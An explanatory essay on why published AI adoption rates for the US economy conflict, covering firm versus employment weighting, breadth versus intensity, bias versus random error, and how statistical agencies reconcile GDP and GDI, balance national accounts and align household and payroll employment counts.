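# Reconciling conflicting measures of how fast AI spreads through the economy

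## The conflicting numbers and what each one counts

The diffusion of a technology is its spread over time, both to new users and to more of the work of existing users. Several organizations track the diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) through the United States economy. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and academic economists ask workers a similar question. Payment companies count the firms that buy AI products, AI companies publish figures for their users and revenue, and statistical agencies estimate how much the economy produces per hour of work. Many of the results are adoption rates, meaning the share of some group (firms, workers, adults) that uses AI by a stated definition in a stated period. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and productivity rely on these rates, as do judgments about whether investment in data centers will earn a return. Published rates for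 the last weeks of 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from those weeks. The Census Bureau conducts the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) of firms every two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) is the Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives. In November 2025 it included one question on AI of any kind and another on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

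Figures for autumn 2026 are more scattered. The consultancy Kent Applied keeps a running table of the Census Bureau's BTOS results, including recent ones, in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October value of an index that Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, builds from its customers' purchases. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the RPS results, including the share of adults who use generative AI at all. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) measures revenue using payments made through Stripe, a payment processor, to nearly 20,000 AI businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers productivity, using a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

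| Figure | Date | Unit | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | December 2025 | Firms, each counted once | Used AI in the past two weeks (BTOS) | Allen |
| 41% | November 2025 | Workers | Used generative AI for work (RPS) | Allen |
| 78% | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employees | Firm uses AI of any kind (SBU) | Allen |
| 54% | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employees | Firm uses LLMs (SBU) | Allen |
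| 25.0% | October 19 to November 1, 2026 | Firms, each counted once | Used AI in the past two weeks, after a change of wording (BTOS) | Kent Applied |
| 56.8% | October 2026 | Firms that are Ramp customers | Paid for an AI product during the month | Kharazian |
| Users: 60.8% | August 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Use generative AI for any purpose (RPS) | Harvard University |
| Revenue: up 103% | Year to November 8, 2026 | AI businesses worldwide | Growth in payments received through Stripe | Tedeschi |
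| Productivity: no effect at about 90% of firms | Published February 2026, looking back three years | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Own judgment of AI's effect at their firm | Yotzov and colleagues |

Crane, Green and Soto (2025) gave the first systematic account of the problem, before any of these figures appeared. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* compared 16 surveys and found adoption rates from about 5 percent to about 40 percent as of mid-2024. Surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers ran from 20 to 40 percent. The economists attributed part of the spread to how each survey measured AI use, but they thought it more important that every survey with data over time showed rapid growth.

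That reassurance has since weakened, because the series no longer all move together. The BTOS rate, which comes from the firm survey, climbed steadily from 17.7 percent at the end of December 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The RPS, the worker survey, shows almost no net growth over a similar period. The share of employed people using generative AI for work was 40.7 percent in November 2025, rose to 45.2 percent in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*), and fell back to 40.5 percent in August.

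### Breadth, intensity and the S-curve

Every percentage in the table except the revenue figure measures how many people or firms use AI, not how much each one uses it. Economists call the first breadth, or the extensive margin, and the second intensity, or the intensive margin. Measured breadth depends on how recent or frequent use must be to count. Allen shows that in the November 2025 RPS, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2 percent had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had done so every day.

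The share of work hours spent using AI depends on both how many people use it and how much time each user spends on it. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of RPS respondents used generative AI for work, and respondents as a whole spent 5.3 percent of their work hours using it. If users work about the same hours as everyone else, the average user spent about 13 percent of working time with it (5.3 ÷ 40.5), or about five hours of a 40-hour week. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The range is far wider among firms. According to Kharazian's figures, the median firm paying for AI through Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $10,200, about 625 times as much. An adoption rate counts a firm of either kind as one adopter.

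Intensity can also change quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* uses polling by the research institute Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos to show that the share of adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. This measure includes AI use for any purpose, so the rise does not contradict the flat RPS figure for work. It does show how much use can grow among people whom a yes-or-no question had already counted as users.

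Breadth tends to follow a characteristic path. The economist Zvi Griliches described it in a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States. In region after region, the share of corn acreage under the new seed rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again toward a ceiling, tracing the shape of an S. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each region:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a sets how early the process starts. At any moment the share grows at a rate of b × P × (1 − P/K), so the gain depends on the current share as well as the speed. With the same b and a ceiling of 100 percent, a technology at 50 percent adoption gains nearly three times as many percentage points in a short period as one at 10 percent. A rise of seven points in one series and three in another is therefore weak evidence about which is spreading faster.

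In a 1963 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield followed American railroads as they replaced steam locomotives with diesels. A railroad with a single diesel counted as an adopter, though most of its trains might run on steam for years afterward. Railroads differed widely in how long they took to replace the rest. A technology's spread within firms follows its own curve, which lags the curve of first adoption.

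Historical comparisons often confuse how widely a technology is used with how intensively it is used. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* lists differences in intensity among the main obstacles to measuring AI, and another Goldschlag essay gives precedents that illustrate the problem. Electricity supplied 9 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1909 and 53 percent twenty years later. Those figures are shares of the power in use, so they include intensity. The other precedents measure only breadth. Industrial robots had reached 12 percent of US manufacturing establishments by 2021, sixty years after the first installation, and the share of employed adults using computers at work rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 49.8 percent in 1997. The 25 percent of firms now using AI is also a measure of breadth, so it isn't comparable to the 53 percent for electricity.

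### Counting firms and counting jobs

Three measures of AI use can give different numbers for the same economy and all be correct. For example, an economy might have three firms: a bakery with 10 employees, a law office with 40 and an insurer with 950. Only the insurer uses AI. The firm-weighted share counts every firm once, so it is one in three, or 33 percent. The employment-weighted share counts each firm by its number of employees, so it is 950 in 1,000, or 95 percent. If 400 of the insurer's staff use AI themselves, the share of workers using it is 400 in 1,000, or 40 percent.

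If the bakery then starts using AI, the firm-weighted share doubles to 67 percent and the employment-weighted share rises from 95 to 96 percent. The choice of weights affects the apparent speed of diffusion as well as its level.

The American economy is nearly as lopsided as the example. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms and provide 26.6 percent of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent and provide 56.2 percent. The largest firms are also the most likely to use AI, so weighting by employment raises the adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports the rate both ways from the same BTOS responses, collected between November 2025 and January 2026. It puts adoption at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. That 14-point difference is less than a quarter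 of the gap between 18 percent and the SBU's 78 percent.

### Three reasons for two numbers to disagree

An analyst has to know what each of two conflicting numbers was meant to measure before asking which is wrong. The target quantity is the exact thing the analyst wants to know, such as the share of US workers who used AI at work last week. Two numbers with different target quantities can both be right. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* defines two such quantities using one set of payment records. A small business is an "adopter" if it has ever paid for an AI service and a "user" if it paid during the period in question. A shop that subscribed in March and cancelled in April stops being a user but remains an adopter, so the count of adopters can keep rising while the count of users falls.

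A mismatch of this kind can reverse a ranking. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms had suggested the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the reversal to differences in the firm surveys' questions. The main European survey covered uses such as marketing, while the American one had covered only the production of goods and services.

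Bias is a different fault, one that pushes a measure in the same direction every time. It usually arises when an analyst uses a proxy, a measured number that stands in for a quantity nobody has measured directly. For example, an analyst might use the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI as a proxy for the share that use it. Ramp warns that its index probably understates use, since some firms rely on free tools and some employees use personal accounts for work. Those omissions recur every month. The sample has more than 85,000 firms, so if it were a simple random sample, chance would move the adoption rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A sample ten times larger would reduce that random error further but would not correct for the missing free users.

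The bias depends on what the index is used to estimate. If the target is the share of all US businesses that pay for AI, free tools no longer matter, but Ramp's customers are unrepresentative if firms that choose such a platform are also quicker to buy software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cites the index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, although the index covers only businesses on Ramp.

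Random errors, unlike bias, are as likely to be too high as too low, so they average out over many measurements. In Kent Applied's table, the BTOS rate for health care and social assistance was 21.6 percent in late January 2026, 18.6 percent two weeks later and 21.8 percent two weeks after that. It is unlikely that AI use really fell by 3 percentage points and recovered within a month. The Census Bureau surveys a different group of firms each time, and Goldschlag puts the standard error of such sector figures, the typical size of a random error, at 1 to 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging six surveys cuts a standard error of 2 points to about 0.8.

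Averaging reduces only this last kind of disagreement. The mean of 18 and 78 percent is 48 percent, which is not the share of any particular population. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, makes the same objection to pooling a survey of managers, an index of payments and a representative survey of US firms into one rate. Reconciling numbers that measure different quantities requires converting one quantity to the other, as with firm and employment weights. Correcting a biased number requires outside evidence on the size of the bias. A single pair of figures can have all three problems, and the size of the gap alone does not show how much each contributes.

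### From access to output

Each measure covers one step in a sequence. A worker first gets access to an AI tool, then uses it. Somebody may pay for it. Some of the worker's tasks change, and eventually the firm may produce more, or produce the same amount with less labor.

The SBU's 78 percent is closest to the start of the chain, because Allen treats it as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. The BTOS and RPS adoption rates measure use by firms and by individuals, respectively. Ramp and Stripe record payments. To study changes in tasks, researchers have detailed survey questions and conversation records, which are samples of user chats that AI companies classify by topic or work task. Labor productivity, meaning inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, is at the end of the chain.

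A firm can use AI without paying for it or, as Benaich points out, pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely open. Using AI doesn't necessarily change much work either. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they did with generative AI. They called the pattern "widespread but shallow" because workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. Among firms that use AI, 44 percent use it to augment workers and 10 percent to replace tasks, according to Census Bureau results that Goldschlag summarizes. Most of the firms that automate tasks automate only a few.

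The step from AI use to higher output is the least certain. RPS respondents reported time savings equal to 2.1 percent of all work hours in August 2026, but a saved hour adds to output only if the worker uses it productively. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment. In a mid-2026 McKinsey survey that Benaich cites, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but only 37 percent credited AI with any gain in operating earnings.

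Some of the benefit of AI shows up in neither revenue nor output figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value to users beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. Someone who plans a holiday with a free chatbot adds to that surplus and to the number of users, but not to AI revenue or measured labor productivity.

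## How statistical agencies reconcile two estimates of the same quantity

National accountants have dealt with conflicting measurements since the 1940s. They have an advantage over anyone comparing AI adoption rates, because an accounting rule requires two of their totals to match. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on the economy's output, and gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the incomes earned producing it.

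When a shopper pays $5 for a loaf of bread, the purchase adds $5 to GDP. The bakery pays $2.00 in wages, $0.30 in sales tax and $2.00 to a miller, and keeps $0.70 as profit. The miller pays $1.50 in wages and keeps $0.50 as profit. The wages, profits and tax come to $5, which is what the loaf adds to GDI. The same holds for every finished product, so for the whole economy GDP and GDI are equal in principle.

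### Two totals from different sources

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, estimates the two totals from different data. The Cleveland Fed (2023) gives this as the main reason they differ in practice and adds that early estimates of both rely on incomplete data.

GDP draws mainly on Census Bureau surveys. According to BEA, these surveys use consistent definitions that suit the national accounts, and statisticians can check them every five years against the much fuller Economic Census. BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) lists the sources for each kind of spending. For household furniture, statisticians start with manufacturers' shipments in census years and adjust for imports and exports. In other years they use surveys of retailers. Services are harder to track. For most of health care, a $3.3 trillion category in 2024, the first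 estimate of a quarter combines payroll and trade-source data with the statisticians' judgment of the trend. Data from a Census survey of service businesses replace these inputs a month or two later.

GDI, whose largest component is employee compensation, draws mainly on administrative records, such as tax returns, that other agencies collect for their own purposes and under their own definitions. BEA adjusts these records to fit its own concepts before using them. BEA (2018) cites published tables that list the adjustments line by line for wages, corporate profits, proprietors' income and several other items, so anyone can trace how a total from the tax authorities became a total in the national accounts.

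Some of the adjustments are large and uncertain. People understate profits to the tax authorities, so BEA has to add an estimate of the missing amount. BEA (2011) listed these corrections among the possible causes of the gap between GDP and GDI, and called them imprecise because timely and comprehensive data did not exist. One source for proprietors' income was a tax study from 2001. Capital gains don't belong in GDI, because a rise in the price of a share is not income from production. But the think tank CEPR argues that taxpayers report some short-term gains as ordinary income, which would make GDI too high, especially when the stock market is rising.

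Nobody has traced the gap to a single cause. In *The Statistical Discrepancy*, Grimm tested whether particular components of the accounts could explain the gap over a 35-year period. Few had a statistically significant relationship with it, and those few explained little of it.

BEA publishes both GDP and GDI without forcing them to agree. It also publishes their simple average and the statistical discrepancy, which is GDP minus GDI.

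### The third quarter of 2025

In January 2026, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) reported that real GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for price changes, had grown at an annual rate of 4.4 percent, a boom, while real GDI had grown at 2.4 percent, an ordinary rate. The average of the two was 3.4 percent.

Three months later, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated GDI growth for the same quarter to 3.5 percent and left GDP growth at 4.4 percent. The revision closed more than half of the gap and lifted the average of the two to 4.0 percent, 0.6 points above the average of the January estimates. BEA gave no reason for the revision in that release.

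The table shows BEA's estimates for this and other quarters. The latest come from its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The September figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), a later edition of the April release.

| Quarter | Date of estimate | GDP growth | GDI growth | Average |
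|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | January 2026 | 2.8% | −2.3% | 0.2% |
| Q3 2025 | January 2026 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Q3 2025 | April 2026 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Q4 2025 | April 2026 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Q2 2026 | September 2026 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Q2 2026 | November 2026 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | November 2026 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

These are annual rates, so the change over three months is about a quarter as large. In the January figures, GDP grew by 1.1 percent during the third quarter of 2025 and GDI by 0.6 percent, which would have widened the discrepancy by 0.5 percent of GDP. After the April revision, it widened by only about 0.2 percent. This agrees with *Gross domestic product : Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where the discrepancy rises from 0.8 percent of GDP in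 the second quarter to 1.0 percent in the third. In the fourth quarter, GDI grew faster than GDP, and the discrepancy fell to 0.5 percent.

A gap in growth rates can appear and close within months, while a gap in levels lasts for years. FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* (2026) gives the annual gap between GDP and gross domestic income (GDI) as 0.0 percent for 2022, 1.2 percent for 2023, 1.0 percent for 2024 and 0.7 percent for 2025. Much of this gap seems to come from the last quarter of 2022, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent and GDI shrank at a rate of 2.3 percent, enough to add about 1.3 percent of GDP to the discrepancy. BEA estimates each new quarter mostly by adding measured growth to the previous level, so an error stays in the level until better data replace it.

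Revisions can remove a large gap. According to the Cleveland Fed, initial estimates for the first quarter of 2022 put GDI 3.4 percent above GDP. Later figures show no discrepancy for 2022 as a whole.

Even the April figures for 2025 are provisional. Every September, BEA adds annual data that were not available before. The data BEA (2026) listed for 2026 include a Census Bureau survey of businesses, tax statistics and federal budget data. BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* lists the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026 as open to revision. The chart in Brown's (2026) *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* shows some of the results. GDP growth is now 0.2 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.1 percent for the first quarter of that year, which BEA had recorded as a contraction of 0.6 percent.

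In the latest quarter the two measures almost coincide, at 4.3 and 4.4 percent. This is only partly reassuring. A month earlier, before BEA had any GDI estimate for the quarter, it had put GDP growth at 3.4 percent. The two measures also share some errors, because BEA uses the same price index to adjust both for inflation. If the index understates inflation by a point, the estimates of real GDP and real GDI growth will both be a point too high and will still agree.

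### Balancing product by product

The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) goes further and removes the discrepancy from its annual accounts. It uses supply and use tables, which divide the economy into more than a hundred product groups, and the supply of each group must equal its uses. Supply is domestic production plus imports, with transport costs, shops' margins and taxes added. Uses are purchases by businesses, households and government, plus investment, exports and additions to stocks. The value of each industry's output must also equal the cost of what it bought from other industries plus the incomes it generated. If every product and every industry balances, GDP is the same whether statisticians add up spending, incomes or production.

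In an invented example, British factories make £80 million worth of garden furniture and importers bring in another £50 million. Margins, transport and taxes add £40 million, so supply is £170 million. Households report buying £140 million worth, hotels and pubs report buying £15 million, and exporters sell £20 million abroad, so total use is £175 million. The two totals should match, so at least one of the six figures is wrong. Statisticians can then look for the least reliable figure. Small importers may fall below the threshold for customs declarations, for example, or households may count second-hand tables as new.

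Agencies can't do this kind of search with only an economy-wide discrepancy. If supply exceeded use by £5 million for some other product, the two errors would cancel and the national discrepancy would be zero, even though the figures for both products were wrong.

BEA applies similar reasoning within GDP, where it estimates furniture from shipments adjusted for trade, but it doesn't use the method to make GDI equal GDP. *Improving GDP Measurement* (Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues, 2013) calls the United States "a key egregious example" of unreconciled estimates. The American practice still has some merit. A balanced account spares users from choosing between two numbers, but it no longer shows how far apart the original evidence was. In January 2026, American users could see that the income data suggested much slower growth than the spending data. Balancing is also slow. The British tables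 take about two years to complete, and until then the ONS also publishes discrepancies.

### A formula for balancing

Statisticians can balance accounts by judgment, as in the furniture example, or by formula. The economists Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade proposed the formula in 1942. It adjusts every figure just enough to satisfy the accounting rules and moves the less reliable figures more. Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, writes the solution as:

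x* = x − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ax

- x is the column of observed figures, and x* is the column of balanced ones.
- A is a matrix with one row for each accounting rule. Its entries are such that figures which obey the rules give Ax = 0.
- V is the variance-covariance matrix of the measurement errors. The diagonal holds the variance of each figure's error, a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth. The other entries hold covariances, which are positive for two figures that tend to err in the same direction.
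- The superscript T transposes a matrix, turning its rows into columns, and the superscript −1 inverts it.

In the formula, Ax is the imbalance, the amount by which the observed figures break the rules. AVAᵀ is the variance of the imbalance, and VAᵀ measures how strongly each figure's error contributes to it. The formula divides the imbalance among the figures in proportion to those contributions. The result is the set of figures closest to the original data among all those that obey the rules, with changes to more reliable figures counting for more.

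Suppose two estimates of the same total are 102 and 98, with unrelated errors whose variances are 1 and 3. The only rule is that the estimates must be equal, so A is the row (1, −1) and Ax = 102 − 98 = 4. V has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so VAᵀ is the column (1, −3) and AVAᵀ = 1 + 3 = 4. The adjustment subtracted from x is VAᵀ × Ax ÷ AVAᵀ = (1, −3) × 4 ÷ 4 = (1, −3). This lowers the first estimate by 1 and raises the second by 3, so both become 101.

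With two estimates, this is a weighted average, with each estimate weighted in proportion to one divided by its error variance. The first estimate gets a weight of three-quarters and the second one-quarter, so the combined estimate is 0.75 × 102 + 0.25 × 98 = 101. Its error variance is 0.75, modestly lower than the better estimate's variance of 1.

Combining the estimates helps less when their errors overlap. If the two errors have a covariance of 0.5 because both estimates use some of the same data, the balanced figure becomes 101.3 and its error variance rises to 0.92, so the second estimate adds hardly anything. An analyst who assumed the errors were unrelated would report an error variance of 0.75 and overstate the figure's precision.

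### What bias does to the result

Now suppose the second estimate omits a category worth 4, such as sales by the smallest firms. Its 98 then accurately measures a smaller quantity than the target. Adding the missing 4 makes both estimates 102. Without that correction, the formula still gives 101, because V describes how widely the errors scatter and contains no information about omissions. This result is 1 too low because the second estimate is 4 too low and has a weight of one quarter.

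Greater precision in a biased estimate can make this error worse. Suppose the second estimate comes from an enormous sample and has a variance of 1, while the first has a variance of 3. The weights swap, the balanced figure falls to 99, and the error is 3. The larger the sample behind a biased source, the more closely the combined figure follows it, which is a reason for caution with the very large datasets that payment and AI companies hold.

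The size of the gap can suggest whether something other than random error separates the two estimates. The variance of their difference is 4, so its standard deviation is 2, and a gap of 4 is two standard deviations. Random errors alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. A gap of 10 would be nearly impossible by chance, and anyone who saw one should look for a difference in coverage or definition before averaging. But the test can't show which source is wrong, and it can't detect a category that both leave out.

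Egginton tested how much this matters on a realistic but simplified version of the British accounts, covering households, the public sector, companies and the rest of the world. The test started with invented "true" figures that obeyed all the accounting rules. Egginton added random errors and biases to them, balanced the result with the formula, and repeated this 500 times. Egginton could then compare the average of the balanced figures with the true figures, which is never possible with real accounts.

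Statisticians seldom know the variances of their own errors, so the trials compared three ways of obtaining V. In the subjective method, statisticians supply the variances from experience. British statisticians had long graded their series by margins of error of under 3 percent, 3 to 10 percent and over 10 percent, and Stone used those grades. The economist Martin Weale showed that the grade for total spending was inconsistent with the grades of its components, at least if the errors were unrelated. Another researcher balanced Australia's accounts with reliability ratings taken from British data. The other two methods estimate V from the figures, using the part of each series that a regression or a smooth trend does not explain.

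When the errors were purely random, the subjective method was right on average, but the regression and trend methods were not. When Egginton added bias, all three did equally poorly, usually giving averages that differed from the truth by more than chance could explain. Egginton recommended the trend method because it was the cheapest, but warned that accounts balanced by regression or trend might be "as misleading to analysts as the observed data itself".

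These trials used one small set of accounts and biases that Egginton chose, so they don't show how large the damage is elsewhere. But the result should hold more widely because, as the worked example shows, the formula cannot separate a bias from the truth. Egginton still considered the data-based methods useful as a diagnostic. If the formula keeps making its biggest adjustments in the same part of the accounts, better surveys are most likely to help there.

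### GDPplus and the missing condition

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes a more elaborate combination of GDP and GDI called GDPplus. Aruoba and colleagues developed the model behind it. They treat true growth as something nobody observes, and GDP and GDI as two noisy readings of it:

E(t) = G(t) + e(t)

I(t) = G(t) + i(t)

G(t) = μ(1 − ρ) + ρG(t − 1) + g(t)

G(t) is true growth in quarter t. E(t) is growth measured by GDP and I(t) is growth measured by GDI, with measurement errors e(t) and i(t). The third line describes how true growth changes from quarter to quarter. Average growth is μ. If growth is above average in one quarter, a fraction ρ of the excess carries over to the next, and g(t) is the part of growth that is new in quarter t.

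If the parameters are known, a standard procedure called the Kalman filter estimates G(t). It predicts this quarter's growth from last quarter's estimate, then moves the prediction toward the two new readings, and moves it further if the readings are more reliable. Unlike BEA's simple average, GDPplus can therefore weight the two measures unequally, and it also uses estimates from earlier quarters.

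How reliable the readings are depends on assumptions about the errors in GDP and GDI. The simplest assumption is that these errors are unrelated to each other and to true growth. Aruoba and colleagues reject the idea that the errors are unrelated to each other, because about 25 percent of what goes into GDP and GDI comes from the same sources. Many of the shared items are especially hard to measure, including government output, housing services and financial services for which customers pay no explicit fee. The economists also doubt that the errors are unrelated to true growth, because earlier work by Jeremy Nalewaik, one of the five, found that the discrepancy between GDP and GDI moves with the business cycle. GDI swings more than GDP in booms and recessions, but the two series alone can't show whether GDP understates the swing or GDI overstates it.

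A model that allows for all these relationships has six unknowns: the variances of g, e and i, and the covariance of each pair. The data supply only five conditions. Writing S for the variance of true growth, which equals the variance of g divided by 1 − ρ², they are:

1. the variance of E = S + 2cov(g, e) + var(e)
2. the variance of I = S + 2cov(g, i) + var(i)
3. the covariance of E and I = S + cov(g, e) + cov(g, i) + cov(e, i)
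4. the covariance of either series with E one quarter earlier = ρ[S + cov(g, e)]
5. the covariance of either series with I one quarter earlier = ρ[S + cov(g, i)]

Longer gaps between quarters give nothing new except ρ, from the rate at which the covariances fade. With six unknowns and five equations, many different economies fit the same data. Here are two, with invented numbers:

| | Case A | Case B |
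|---|---|---|
| Variance of true growth, S | 9 | 10 |
| Covariance of g with each error | 0 | −1 |
| Variance of each error | 3 | 4 |
| Covariance between the two errors | 1 | 2 |
| *Resulting variance of E and of I* | 12 | 12 |
| *Resulting covariance of E and I* | 10 | 10 |
| *Resulting covariance one quarter apart* | 9ρ | 9ρ |

An analyst can see only the last three rows, which are identical across the cases. In case B the economy is more volatile, and both official measures understate its swings. An analyst who assumed case A when case B was true would trust the combined figure too much. A longer history of GDP and GDI would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the same five quantities more precise.

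One option is to supply the missing condition by judgment. Aruoba and colleagues assume a value for the ratio of the variance of true growth to the variance of measured GDP growth. This ratio is 0.75 in case A and 0.83 in case B, and they prefer 0.80 for the real economy.

The other way is to add a third series. It has to respond to true growth, and its own errors must be unrelated to the errors in GDP and GDI. Aruoba and colleagues use the change in the unemployment rate:

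U(t) = κ + λG(t) + u(t)

Here κ is a constant, λ measures how strongly unemployment responds to growth, and u is unrelated to e and i, though it may be related to g. First, the covariance of U with E one quarter earlier is λ times the quantity in condition 4, so dividing that covariance by the quantity gives λ. Next, the covariance of U and E in the same quarter is λ[S + cov(g, e)] + cov(g, u), in which cov(g, u) is now the only unknown. Finally, the covariance of E with U one quarter earlier is ρ[λS + cov(g, u)], which gives S. In the invented example, S would come out as either 9 or 10, and the five original conditions would then determine the other unknowns.

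The second step works only if u and e are unrelated, so the choice of the third series matters. Most economic data come from business surveys, many of which BEA already uses in GDP or GDI. Aruoba and colleagues point out that even a business survey BEA doesn't use could be unsuitable, because if it over-represents large firms as the other surveys do, its errors will resemble theirs. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey, which can include workers at firms that pay no tax. Lists of businesses miss those firms because the lists derive from tax records. Unemployment also needs no adjustment for prices, so an error in the price index can't affect it.

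Fitted to data from 1960 to 2011, the three-series model implied a ratio of 0.82, close to the 0.80 that the economists had picked by judgment. Growth was also steadier in the combined series, with a correlation of 0.63 between one quarter and the next, against 0.33 for GDP and 0.47 for GDI. Aruoba and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of the unemployment errors is still an assumption, but readers can at least judge it from how the household survey works.

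GDPplus has the same problem as Egginton's three methods. The model assumes that e and i average zero, so any growth missing from both GDP and GDI is missing from GDPplus too. GDP, GDI and GDPplus all grew by an average of about 3.0 percent a year over the period. The method changes the estimated timing of growth but has almost no effect on the estimated total.

Working with growth rates offers some protection against bias. If a survey always misses a tenth of sales, it will record 90 when the truth is 100 and 99 when the truth is 110, so measured and true growth are both 10 percent. For this reason, the monthly retail survey calculates growth only from firms that reported in both the current and the previous month. The protection disappears if the missing share changes. If the survey goes from missing a tenth of sales to missing a fifth, it will record a fall from 90 to 88 while true sales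 rise from 100 to 110.

### From people to jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes two estimates of US employment every month. One comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, which also supplies the unemployment rate. The other comes from a survey of about 120,000 businesses and government agencies, which report how many people are on their payrolls. The two estimates differ by millions, and in some months one rises while the other falls.

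They have different target quantities. The household survey counts people who work and the payroll survey counts jobs, so a nurse with posts at two hospitals is one person in the first and two jobs in the second. A self-employed plumber appears only in the household survey. BLS therefore publishes an adjusted version of the household figure that follows the payroll definition as closely as the data allow. An invented town with 1,000 employed residents shows how the adjustment works:

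| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Employed residents in the household survey | | 1,000 |
| Subtract farm workers | −20 | 980 |
| Subtract the self-employed | −60 | 920 |
| Subtract unpaid workers in family businesses | −5 | 915 |
| Subtract people working in private homes | −10 | 905 |
| Subtract people on unpaid leave | −15 | 890 |
| Add second jobs | +45 | 935 |

Suppose the payroll survey finds 950 jobs in the town. The household figure was 50 higher than this before the adjustment and is 15 lower after it, so the original gap was misleading about both the direction and the size of the disagreement.

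BLS can make these adjustments without deciding which survey is more reliable. It takes the size of each one from the household survey, whose interviewers ask people whether they are self-employed and whether they hold a second job. Without those questions, BLS could not distinguish the difference in definitions from error.

Only the remaining 15 jobs need to be explained by error, which could come from either survey. The household survey has the smaller sample, and its totals depend on population estimates that can miss recent immigrants. New businesses enter the payroll survey late, so BLS estimates their jobs with a statistical model. Once a year, BLS compares the payroll figures with unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every employer, and corrects the figures to match. This comparison uses outside evidence to test for bias, which neither survey could do by itself.

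### The order of work

These practices imply that agencies should align the concepts first, then look for bias, and only then weight the estimates. BEA converts tax records to its own definitions and estimates the income that taxpayers leave out before it averages GDI with GDP. In the invented town, aligning the concepts changed the apparent disagreement from +50 to −15, so an investigation of the original gap would have started from a number that mostly reflected differences in definition. In the example of 102 and 98, finding the omitted category removed the disagreement, so no weighting was needed.

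Weighting comes last because it removes the evidence used in the other two steps. Setting both estimates to 101 eliminates the gap of 4 that might have helped someone find the missing category.

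## Surveys of firms

The lowest and highest adoption rates for late 2025, 18 and 78 percent, both come from surveys of American firms. Allen argues that the gap probably comes mainly from which firms each survey samples and how it weights them. If so, the BTOS and SBU results are largely consistent, and changing the weights should bring the two rates close together. The Census Bureau publishes BTOS results by firm size, so anyone can test this.

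### How the BTOS works

The Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million employers, which it replaces entirely each year. The sample excludes farms, railroads, government and a few other groups. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau splits the sample into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks.

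Two consecutive BTOS readings come from different firms. Readings 12 weeks apart are a better guide to change because they come from the same panel, unless a new sample has started in between. An average of six consecutive readings covers the full sample once.

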